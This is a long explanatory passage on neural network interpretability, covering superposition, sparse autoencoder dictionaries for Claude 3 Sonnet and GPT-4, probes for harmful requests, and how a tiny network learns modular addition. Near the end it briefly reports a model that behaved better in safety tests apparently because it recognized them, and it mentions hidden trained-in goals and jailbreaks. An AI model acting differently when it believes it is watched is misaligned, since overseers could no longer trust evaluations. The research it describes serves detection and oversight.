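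If each feature is active half the time, the pentagon's average error rises to about 1.47, so ignoring three features, with an error of 0.75, becomes the better option. Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Many properties of text and images seem to be sparse; few sentences, for example, mention a fireboat.

### How many directions fit

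Two dimensions leave little room for features, but large networks have thousands of dimensions. In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Olah and colleagues gave this as the mathematical basis of superposition.

A short calculation shows why. Pick two directions at random in n dimensions. The chance that they overlap by more than ε, positively or negatively, is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Among N random directions there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than ε is below N²e^(−nε²/2). If this number is no greater than 1, at least one set of N directions must have no such pair. It is therefore possible to fit

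N = e^(nε²/4)

directions in which every pair is within ε of perpendicular.

Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 dimensions. With ε = 0.1, which allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees, the formula gives roughly 60 million directions, more than 8,000 times the number that can be exactly perpendicular. Doubling the dimensions squares the result. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, which is useless in small spaces. For 512 dimensions the minimum is only three directions, although 512 perpendicular ones exist.

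A network could not use all 60 million at once, because the interference adds up. If ten active features each overlap with an eleventh by 0.1, all with the same sign, the eleventh will seem fully present when it is absent. Random overlaps are usually about 1/√7,168 ≈ 0.012, much smaller than the permitted maximum, and they partly cancel out. With a hundred other features active, the typical error in a reading is then about √100 × 0.012 = 0.12, which a network could tolerate. With several thousand active, the error would be nearly as large as the signal.

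The number of features that can be recovered also depends on the method used to read them. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs nearly as many dimensions as the square of the number active, or roughly 10,000 for a hundred active features. A slower method, which searches for the smallest set of features that would explain the numbers, needs only about as many dimensions as there are active features, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The next layer of a neural network can't run such a search. It multiplies, adds and applies σ once, so it can probably use fewer features than someone analysing the same numbers with the slower method could recover.

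### Storing features and computing with them

So far the network has only had to store features and return them. A useful network also has to derive new features from old ones, for example "front of a car" from "headlight" and "radiator grille". This requires a nonlinear step, and each neuron in a transformer's MLP block provides one. Computation in superposition would mean that a network calculates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

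Computing with shared neurons is harder than using them only for storage. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of simple yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family provably needs to be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. They also review networks that people have built by hand to compute with shared neurons. These examples show that such computation is possible, but not whether ordinary training produces networks that do it.

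In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues published a small trained network that appeared to do this. It received 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and its MLP block had to compute the ReLU of each one. This would normally take 100 neurons, but the block had only 50. With 50 neurons, it could have computed half the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 would be 1/12, or about 0.083. When inputs were sparse, the trained network had a lower error than this. It used combinations of neurons to reproduce each function at about 70% of its proper strength.

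*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation for the low error. The network stored its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Such directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so each input arrived at the output with traces of the other 99 mixed in. The neurons could lower the error just by correcting for this mixing, without computing the 100 ReLU functions.

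To test this, they built an equivalent network in which they could control the mixing separately. Its target was

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the table M determines how much of each input leaks into the others. With the original network's mixing, they reproduced its results. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. Its advantage grew as they increased the mixing, up to a point, and a table of random numbers worked almost as well as the original one. They also took a network that had learned with mixing and continued its training without. It returned to the baseline at once, which rules out the possibility that the mixing merely helped training find a clever solution.

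The word "probably" in their title is warranted, because the solution they constructed from M alone showed the same general pattern as the trained network but did not reach as low an error. Part of the mechanism therefore remains unexplained. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author, had also worked on the original model. Their result removes a leading example of computation in superposition but does not affect the evidence for storage in superposition, since the toy models of 2022 did not rely on such mixing.

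### A second look at the same neurons

Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 and called it a working hypothesis. He had helped write *Zoom In* and, with Olah, had found the circuit in which the car signal spread into dog neurons. He now thinks both famous examples were errors, caused largely by weak tools.

The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined these neurons. Feature visualization searches for the image that activates a neuron most strongly. InceptionV1 was trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur easily appear in the result even if the neuron responds to something else. The team therefore constrained the search to images that activate the neuron much as real photographs do. They also looked for the images that suppress it most strongly.

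With these changes, 4e:55 turned out to respond to V shapes. A fox's pointed face activates it, and so do flames, the tapering front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. The fireboat is better evidence than the fox, because jets of water have no cat or car features.

Unlike the original description, "V shape" can be shown to be wrong, though it may be vague enough to fit many pictures after the fact. If it is right, a plain V drawn on a blank background should activate the neuron, and a cat photographed so that its face looks round should not. The description also has to account for the furry legs that Olah and colleagues reported. They tested their curve detectors on drawn shapes, and the same test would suit 4e:55.

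高 reports that the team traced the connections of the supposed dog neurons and ablated parts of the circuit. They concluded that these neurons detect an object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Dogs in photographs often fit this description, as do cars seen from the front. At this stage, the information "facing forwards" is added to the car signal, which then continues to the parts of the network that recognize cars. The old visualizations showed dogs because the network had so many dog-related neurons that the search kept arriving at dogs.

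In the example with neurons A to D, the car is in superposition only if some later neuron adds A and B and subtracts C and D, because the network could not otherwise recover the car. Cammarata writes that in InceptionV1 "nothing reads that combination," which is the most damaging point against superposition. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another with the right shape.

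### Networks with more room and less

The last layer of InceptionV1 seemed even harder to interpret than 4e:55, since almost none of its neurons had an obvious meaning. Cammarata blames the network's design for making the later layers overflow. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He finds 99–100% of the neurons in this version's last layer easy to interpret.

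The figure applies to the improved network. When Cammarata retrains the original InceptionV1 design, the deep layers are still messy. But the experiment is evidence against a shortage of neurons as the cause. If the old network had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, the improved network, which is the same size, should have mixed them too.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, rather than combining more unrelated things as superposition suggests they should. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car.

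In the most extreme test, as 高 describes it, the team reduced layer 3b, the early layer with the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the bottleneck. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten narrower curve detectors, and two others responded to various round shapes.

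This result is less decisive than it looks, because the toy model's mathematics gives little reason to expect much superposition there. Superposition is useful when features are rare and seldom occur together, but curves appear in almost every photograph, and curves at slightly different angles often occur together. The deeper layers, which represent things like particular breeds of dog, are a fairer test, and the 300-fold range of sizes is the more relevant evidence about those layers.

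### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated, and Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one meaning during training, then extends to something similar, then to something similar to that. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

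In an imaginary example from vision, a neuron begins by detecting rapeseed flowers. It then starts responding to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step was reasonable.

As the broccoli shows, a person can find a sensible route between almost any two things with enough steps, so a plausible story about a finished neuron is weak evidence for the theory. Researchers can test the theory by saving copies of the network during training and checking whether the meanings appeared in the proposed order. For example, the neuron should have responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself". Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow in this way and that the pattern held wherever he looked. Superposition predicts no such order, because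 unrelated things can share a neuron as long as they rarely occur together.

If he is right, researchers can study a neuron's collection of meanings directly to learn how the network groups things. But a neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" still has more than one meaning, and a researcher who follows its connections has to know which meaning is involved on a given input. There may still be 25 possible connections between two such neurons, although they become easier to guess.

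### What remains of superposition

The essay attracted a lot of attention and some sharp criticism, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

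Nanda's judgement is defensible even if Cammarata is right about every neuron in InceptionV1, because superposition can still occur in other networks. Regardless of what the cat neuron represents, tens of millions of nearly perpendicular directions fit into a few thousand dimensions, and the toy models of 2022 show that networks can learn to use such arrangements when features are sparse.

However, the features in the toy models are usually unrelated, so the network has nothing to group. This matters to Cammarata's argument because real pictures and texts are full of related things, and a network short of space can merge two kinds of car into one neuron with little loss. The toy models therefore show that superposition can happen, but not how much of it occurs in a network that can group related features instead.

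Superposition is more likely in a language model's residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the stream of a well-trained transformer that is close to its full capacity, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The need for compression is also much greater in the stream. And when researchers broke a model's MLP weights into separate working components, they found fewer components than neurons, whereas computation in superposition should produce more.

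In Kimi K2, about 47 million neurons write to the stream, each by adding a fixed list of 7,168 numbers. No more than 7,168 of these lists can be mutually perpendicular, so millions of them must overlap. This overlap alone doesn't prove superposition, because many neurons may write variations of the same few features, and the definition Shi and colleagues use also requires a way to read the separate features back. But if the model tracks more than 7,168 independent properties of a text, which seems likely, their directions in the stream must overlap.

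Neurons can be readable even when the stream is crowded. In the pentagon, the constant of −0.31 cancelled the interference from a neighbouring feature, and ReLU removed what was left below zero. A neuron in a transformer can likewise read one direction from a stream in which thousands of others slightly overlap with it, and stay at zero unless its feature is strongly present. Its activation could then have a clear meaning even though no single number in the stream did. This fits what Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, where a neuron in a language model added two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

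Cammarata says that his finding is not a complete solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. His evidence from InceptionV1 is also of little relevance to the stream, because the original InceptionV1 doesn't have one. The stream has no neurons, and its individual numbers need not mean anything, as the rotation argument showed. Researchers still need another method to find the directions of the features it contains.

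## Listing the concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet: 34 million entries and still incomplete

In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic published millions of directions extracted from the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a method they had shown eight months earlier to work on a single-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method also worked on a large model, where the main worry had been that it would fail. Researchers have since learned a lot about what such a list of directions leaves out, and Google DeepMind has moved much of its effort away from the method.

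### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method relies on superposition, which implies that each recorded stream is a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers can record the sums but don't know the list, so they train a sparse autoencoder to learn one, called a dictionary, from a large number of recorded streams.

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present. For entry i, this strength is

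fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where x is the stream, eᵢ is a list of weights as long as the stream, and bᵢ is a constant. The dot stands for the same multiplying and adding up that a neuron does.

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the stream from these strengths:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to entry i, and c is a list of constants. Training adjusts all of these weights and constants to minimize

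loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real stream and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the contribution of every active entry. Without it, the autoencoder could spread each stream over thousands of entries, and the result would be no easier to read than the original. The penalty includes the length of the direction, ‖dᵢ‖, to close a loophole. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

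Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the dictionary should contain. Researchers label the entries afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts that activate them.

As a side effect, the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a concept is present. Suppose a single direction of length 1 is present with strength a, and the autoencoder gives it strength f. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, so the best f would be 2.5 below a, and a concept with a strength below 2.5 would not register. They had scaled the streams so that the average squared length equals the number of dimensions. In a stream as wide as Kimi K2's, the typical length would be about 85, so a reduction of 2.5 matters little for a strong concept but can hide a faint one.

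### What the dictionaries contained

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Entries | Dead entries | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
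| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

So the list of 34 million effectively has about 12 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token, less than 0.001% of the largest dictionary. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so their squared error was at most 35% of the squared error from always guessing the average stream.

One entry in the largest dictionary activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including descriptions in Chinese, Greek and Vietnamese. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the entry's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

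Another entry activated on mistakes in computer code and affected how the model handled them. It responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to "rihgt" in walking directions in English. Forcing it to be active made the model report an error in a correct program. Forcing it far below zero on a faulty program made the model give the output the program would have produced without the fault.

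The autoencoder did more than rediscover individual neurons. In a random sample of entries from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

All of this is evidence that when an entry is strongly active, its concept is usually present. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether an entry activates every time its concept is present, which matters just as much for a list that is supposed to be complete.

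### The missing boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and tens of streets in many of them. To find out whether the dictionary had an entry for each borough, the researchers gave the model the borough's name, took the five most active entries and had Claude describe what activated them. A person then judged whether any description was specific to that borough. The largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of London's 32 boroughs, so about 13 were missing.

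The missing concepts tended to be rare ones. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had about an even chance of having its own entry when

entries in use ≈ 1 / frequency of the concept

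A dictionary with 12 million entries in use has an even chance of including a concept that is mentioned roughly once per 12 million tokens. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the same chance would require about a billion entries in use. This makes sense because an entry for such a rare concept improves the reconstruction of only one token in a billion, so training would reduce the error more by using that entry for almost any more common concept.

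Each dictionary entry needs two lists of weights, eᵢ and dᵢ, both as long as the stream. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's dimensions, but for a stream as wide as Kimi K2's, a dictionary with a billion entries would take about 14 trillion parameters. That is nearly 14 times as many as Kimi K2 has, and the dictionary would describe only one layer.

The computing needed for training rises even faster, because it depends on the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps. If a concept must appear a certain number of times in the text for the autoencoder to learn it, learning concepts ten times rarer takes ten times as many entries and ten times as much text, and therefore a hundred times as much computing. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They estimated that finding them all, in every layer, would take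 much more computing than training the model had taken.

The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no entry of its own by combining other entries. Templeton and colleagues point out that one entry for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Some of the missing boroughs may be represented this way. The 60% is therefore the share of boroughs with their own entry, and the model itself may not have a separate direction for each borough.

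### What the reconstruction loses

The reconstruction error captures more of what a dictionary misses, because it includes concepts that nobody thought to check. Researchers can test how much the error matters by replacing the stream with its reconstruction at one layer and running the rest of the model from there. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a 16-million-entry dictionary for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

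The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage with what happens when someone sets the whole stream to zero:

score = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

In an invented example, the normal loss is 2 and substituting zeros raises it to 12. A reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.18 then scores (12 − 2.18) / (12 − 2) = 98.2%. Zeros damage the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Language models also improve slowly with more compute, so a small rise in loss cancels the gain from a tenfold increase. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the comparison with training compute.

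Some of the loss comes from the method and not from the size of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps the k strongest entries and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the underestimated strengths, and with two further changes to training it left only 7% of the entries dead. They then fitted a formula to the errors of many GPT-4 dictionaries. With k = 128, it simplifies to approximately

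unexplained share of variance = 2.1 n^(−0.22) + 0.18

where n is the number of entries. For 16 million entries this gives about 23%, and for 160 million about 21%. However large n becomes, 18% remains.

This extrapolation is uncertain, but the formula fit the data much better with a constant term. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain random noise, or structures other than sparse sums of directions. Researchers could ignore random noise, but noise shouldn't be useful to the model, and the fall in GPT-4's performance shows that at least part of what the 16 million entries missed was useful.

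### Different lists for the same model

Even for the part of the stream that dictionaries explain, the list depends on how researchers make it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal list as unique, complete and made up of entries that don't break down into simpler ones, but dictionaries fall short on all three counts.

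Larger dictionaries often split an entry into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also contained earthquake entries with no counterpart in the smallest. Leask and colleagues, working mostly on GPT-2 small, separated the two effects by adding entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some entries improved the reconstruction of the model's activations, so the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. Others made it worse because they repeated something the dictionary already covered.

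Splitting doesn't always lead to simpler concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe any coloured shape, but a blue square needs two active entries. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one active entry at a time and so has a lower sparsity penalty, but it no longer represents colour and shape separately. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, an entry for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

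The sparsity penalty can also leave gaps in entries that look reliable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an entry in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B that activated on words beginning with S, but not on "short". The loss formula from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" contains both with strength 1. Activating a separate entry for each adds a penalty of 2λ. But training can make the direction of the "short" entry the sum of the two. This combined direction has length √2, so activating that entry alone gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2 λ ≈ 1.41λ. The "starts with S" entry then stays at zero for this word.

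The model still had the information about the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues had the model name the first letter of "short", ablating the "short" entry had a large effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that entry, ablating it no longer had much effect. They found such absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested. A developer therefore could not assume that a dictionary's entry for deception would activate on every kind of deception, because a common kind might have its own entry that had absorbed the general one.

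Training the same autoencoder twice also gives different lists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values. They matched the entries of the two resulting dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its weights and directions were similar enough. In dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

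Some of these unshared entries were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the nearest entry in the other dictionary was unrelated. Dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty like Anthropic's overlapped more than those that keep the k strongest entries, so Sonnet's may be more stable than these figures suggest. But the overlap shrank as dictionaries grew, and Sonnet's were far larger.

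The disagreement may matter less than it appears from the percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the entries that recur from run to run contribute most to rebuilding the stream and preserving the model's predictions. Entries that don't recur have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But groups of them tend to cover the same few dimensions in every run. An autoencoder can describe a plane with many different pairs of directions, so two runs may find the same plane but describe it with different pairs.

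### A number on a curve

Researchers have sometimes worked out what shape a dictionary was dividing up. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although it receives tokens and not characters.

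When the researchers averaged the stream separately for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A single direction can still seem to represent the count, because measuring the stream along one direction predicted it with 98.5% of the variance explained.

Placing counts along a curve instead of a straight line lets a neuron detect values near a particular count. On a line, a neuron's reading can only rise or fall steadily with the count, so the neuron can detect "at least 42" but not "about 42". On a circle, a neuron that reads along the direction of the angle θ₀ receives cos(θ − θ₀) from the count at angle θ, which is largest at θ₀ and falls off on both sides. But 150 counts on one circle would be only 2.4 degrees apart, too close to tell neighbours apart reliably. Bending the curve through a few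 more dimensions separates them better and still takes far fewer than one dimension per count.

Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses the curve. They took a text whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the part of the stream in these six dimensions with the average for a different character count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Their dictionary of 10 million entries described the curve with ten entries, one active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and so on. Using the two or three that were active at a time, the researchers could reconstruct the curve closely, and they found similar entries in dictionaries of other sizes. The dictionary had therefore captured the character count but split it into ten entries, and someone reading the list would have had to notice that they belonged together. Gurnee and colleagues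 call this extra work a "complexity tax".

They also report making little progress before they looked at the dictionary entries, because they had been searching for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Once they had the curve, its geometry explained the line breaks more simply than the entries did. They already knew what a character count was, which helped, and a curve for a less familiar quantity would be harder to recognize.

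Other concepts have similar shapes. Leask and colleagues mention that Joshua Engels and others had earlier found a group of dictionary entries for GPT-2 that represents the days of the week as a circle.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) considers it well supported that networks represent many things as directions. The plan to list every feature depends on a stronger claim, the strong feature hypothesis, that networks represent everything this way and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. If that were true, a long enough list would describe the model completely, and developers could check it for anything dangerous.

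Smith, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that a model can contain knowledge that no direction represents. A calculator can compute that 37 × 48 = 1,776, although no part of it represents that fact. If a model's knowledge of London works partly like this, a larger dictionary may never include the missing boroughs, because there would be no directions for them.

He also gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. It has a clear purpose, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, researchers could collect thousands of texts that activated it and still not know what it was for. They would have to understand the procedure that used it.

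Making the dictionary larger doesn't solve this, and at some point it makes the list less useful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could have an entry for every possible stream. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry at a time but explain nothing. Smith compares this to a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who gives every number its own name and so loses the number system.

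Smith's arguments don't rule out that most of what matters in a language model has a direction, and he calls the success of the search for features "quite dramatic". But in a later review he wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong hypothesis was wrong. The character count supports this later view, because the model represents it as a curve, and none of the ten entries means much without the others.

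Researchers can use an incomplete list to find an example of worrying behaviour, because one clear finding is enough. Showing that a model has no such behaviour requires knowing that nothing is missing from the list.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an incomplete dictionary could still be the best tool available for a practical task, recognizing when a user of Gemma 2 9B wants help with something harmful. They compared dictionaries with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples.

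The training data contained harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised. A few, for example, were harmless questions about the number of words in a harmful-sounding text. The main test used different data and jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers expected dictionary entries to do well on this test because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

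The linear probe instead generalized better than the dictionary entries. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one, the probe scored 1.0 on the training data and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single dictionary entry could fit the training examples well. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

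Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstructed streams. On unfamiliar requests, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original streams, or 0.039 lower with the improved dictionaries. The part of the stream that the dictionaries failed to reconstruct therefore contained information about harmful intent. Losing that information can't account for everything that went wrong, and they were unsure what explained the rest. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts.

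The dictionaries did help clean up the data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. Without this cleanup, the linear probe would probably have learned the same shortcut, so part of its success was due to the dictionary. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when looking for flaws in datasets. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how their promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative for comparison.

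One negative result on one task would not have been enough to change Google DeepMind's plans, but other teams had also reported disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and on steering them, so the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced the team's wider change of strategy in December 2025, acknowledges that the researchers spent much of 2024 trying to lower the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity without knowing what a lower error would allow anyone to do.

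They contrast this with a case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in the company's safety tests, apparently because it had become better at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this recognition from the stream, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which many had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did no better than simple steering. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

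### What the dictionaries are still good for

The DeepMind researchers still recommend sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody was looking for. These autoencoders have helped researchers uncover a goal that others had trained into a model and hidden from them, and have shown that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team advises building a dataset for it instead.

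This advice is consistent with both sets of results. Smith and colleagues trained their probes on 4,046 labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues had compared their dictionary entries with directions computed from only one or a few examples, and the entries worked better. In most cases the directions failed to steer Claude 3 Sonnet as intended, even where the entries succeeded. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, but afterwards a single well-chosen prompt may be enough to find a useful entry.

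Templeton and colleagues told the model to forget a word. The model replied that it had, although a transformer can't delete something from its context on request. They found that an entry for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before this reply. When they raised the entry's activation to twice its maximum, the model produced the word and explained that it could not really forget. They write that they might not have predicted this entry. A researcher who had to choose a concept beforehand would more likely have looked for lying.

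## Addition in a tiny network and in Claude 3.5 Haiku: what tracing a computation takes

Even a complete list of a model's features would not show how the model computes one feature from another. To find that out, researchers trace a computation from input to output. Addition is convenient to trace because they can run a network on every problem of a given size and compare its method with methods people already know. They have traced addition in a network with 512 neurons and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model.

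### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with only about 227,000 parameters on addition modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

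The network turns each number into rotations. For a frequency k, it represents the number a as a point on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, stored as a cosine and a sine. With k = 1, each number is about 3.19 degrees further round than the one before, so 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9. Adding these angles gives 414.2 degrees, which automatically wraps round to 54.2 degrees, the angle of 17, because a full turn is 360 degrees.

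The network stores cosines and sines, so it has to add the angles using two standard formulas:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The attention and MLP blocks carry out these multiplications. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over a few frequencies k. The same kind of formula splits each cosine into a part that depends on a + b, which the network has just computed, and a part that depends on c. The second part is a constant for each answer, so the network can store it as a weight.

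For c = 17, every frequency gives a score of 1, the highest possible value. With frequency 1 alone, c = 18 would score 0.9985, so a small inaccuracy could make the network choose 18. Frequency 50 easily separates 17 from 18, which scores −0.94. However, it gives 69 a score of 0.9985, because 50 × (130 − 69) = 3,050 is only one less than a multiple of 113. The wrong answers that score close to 17 are different for each frequency, and only 17 scores highly on both.

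The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, three of the possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The best wrong answers, 1 and 33, tie. The correct answer leads by about 2.4, compared with 0.0015 for a single frequency.

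### Checking the explanation

Nobody had programmed the network to use circles, and researchers who expect waves can find them in many things, so Nanda and colleagues tested each step separately.

They first examined the table of weights that converts neuron activations into scores for the 113 answers. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it almost exactly. When they measured the neurons' activations along these directions, they found the cosines and sines of a + b that the algorithm requires, which explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

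Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the cosines and sines of a single frequency. When they replaced all 433 with their formulas at once, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change. This is close to the replacement test that Jonas and Kording discussed for the microprocessor.

Finally, they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that the network would get by giving every answer the same probability. When they instead kept only the ten directions, the loss was half that of the unmodified network. The rest of the output was therefore slightly harmful, and was probably left over from an earlier stage of training.

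That earlier stage had puzzled researchers. Networks like this one first memorize their training examples and fail on all others. Much later, they suddenly begin to answer new problems correctly, a change called grokking. This network did so after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could measure how much the network relied on them at each point in training. The circular method had been developing steadily since about pass 1,400, while test results did not improve. The jump came later, as training removed the memorized answers.

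This explanation is about as complete as any of a trained network. Nanda and colleagues say it took a lot of manual work and that the measures they derived from it apply only to small networks on this one task.

### Clocks and pizzas

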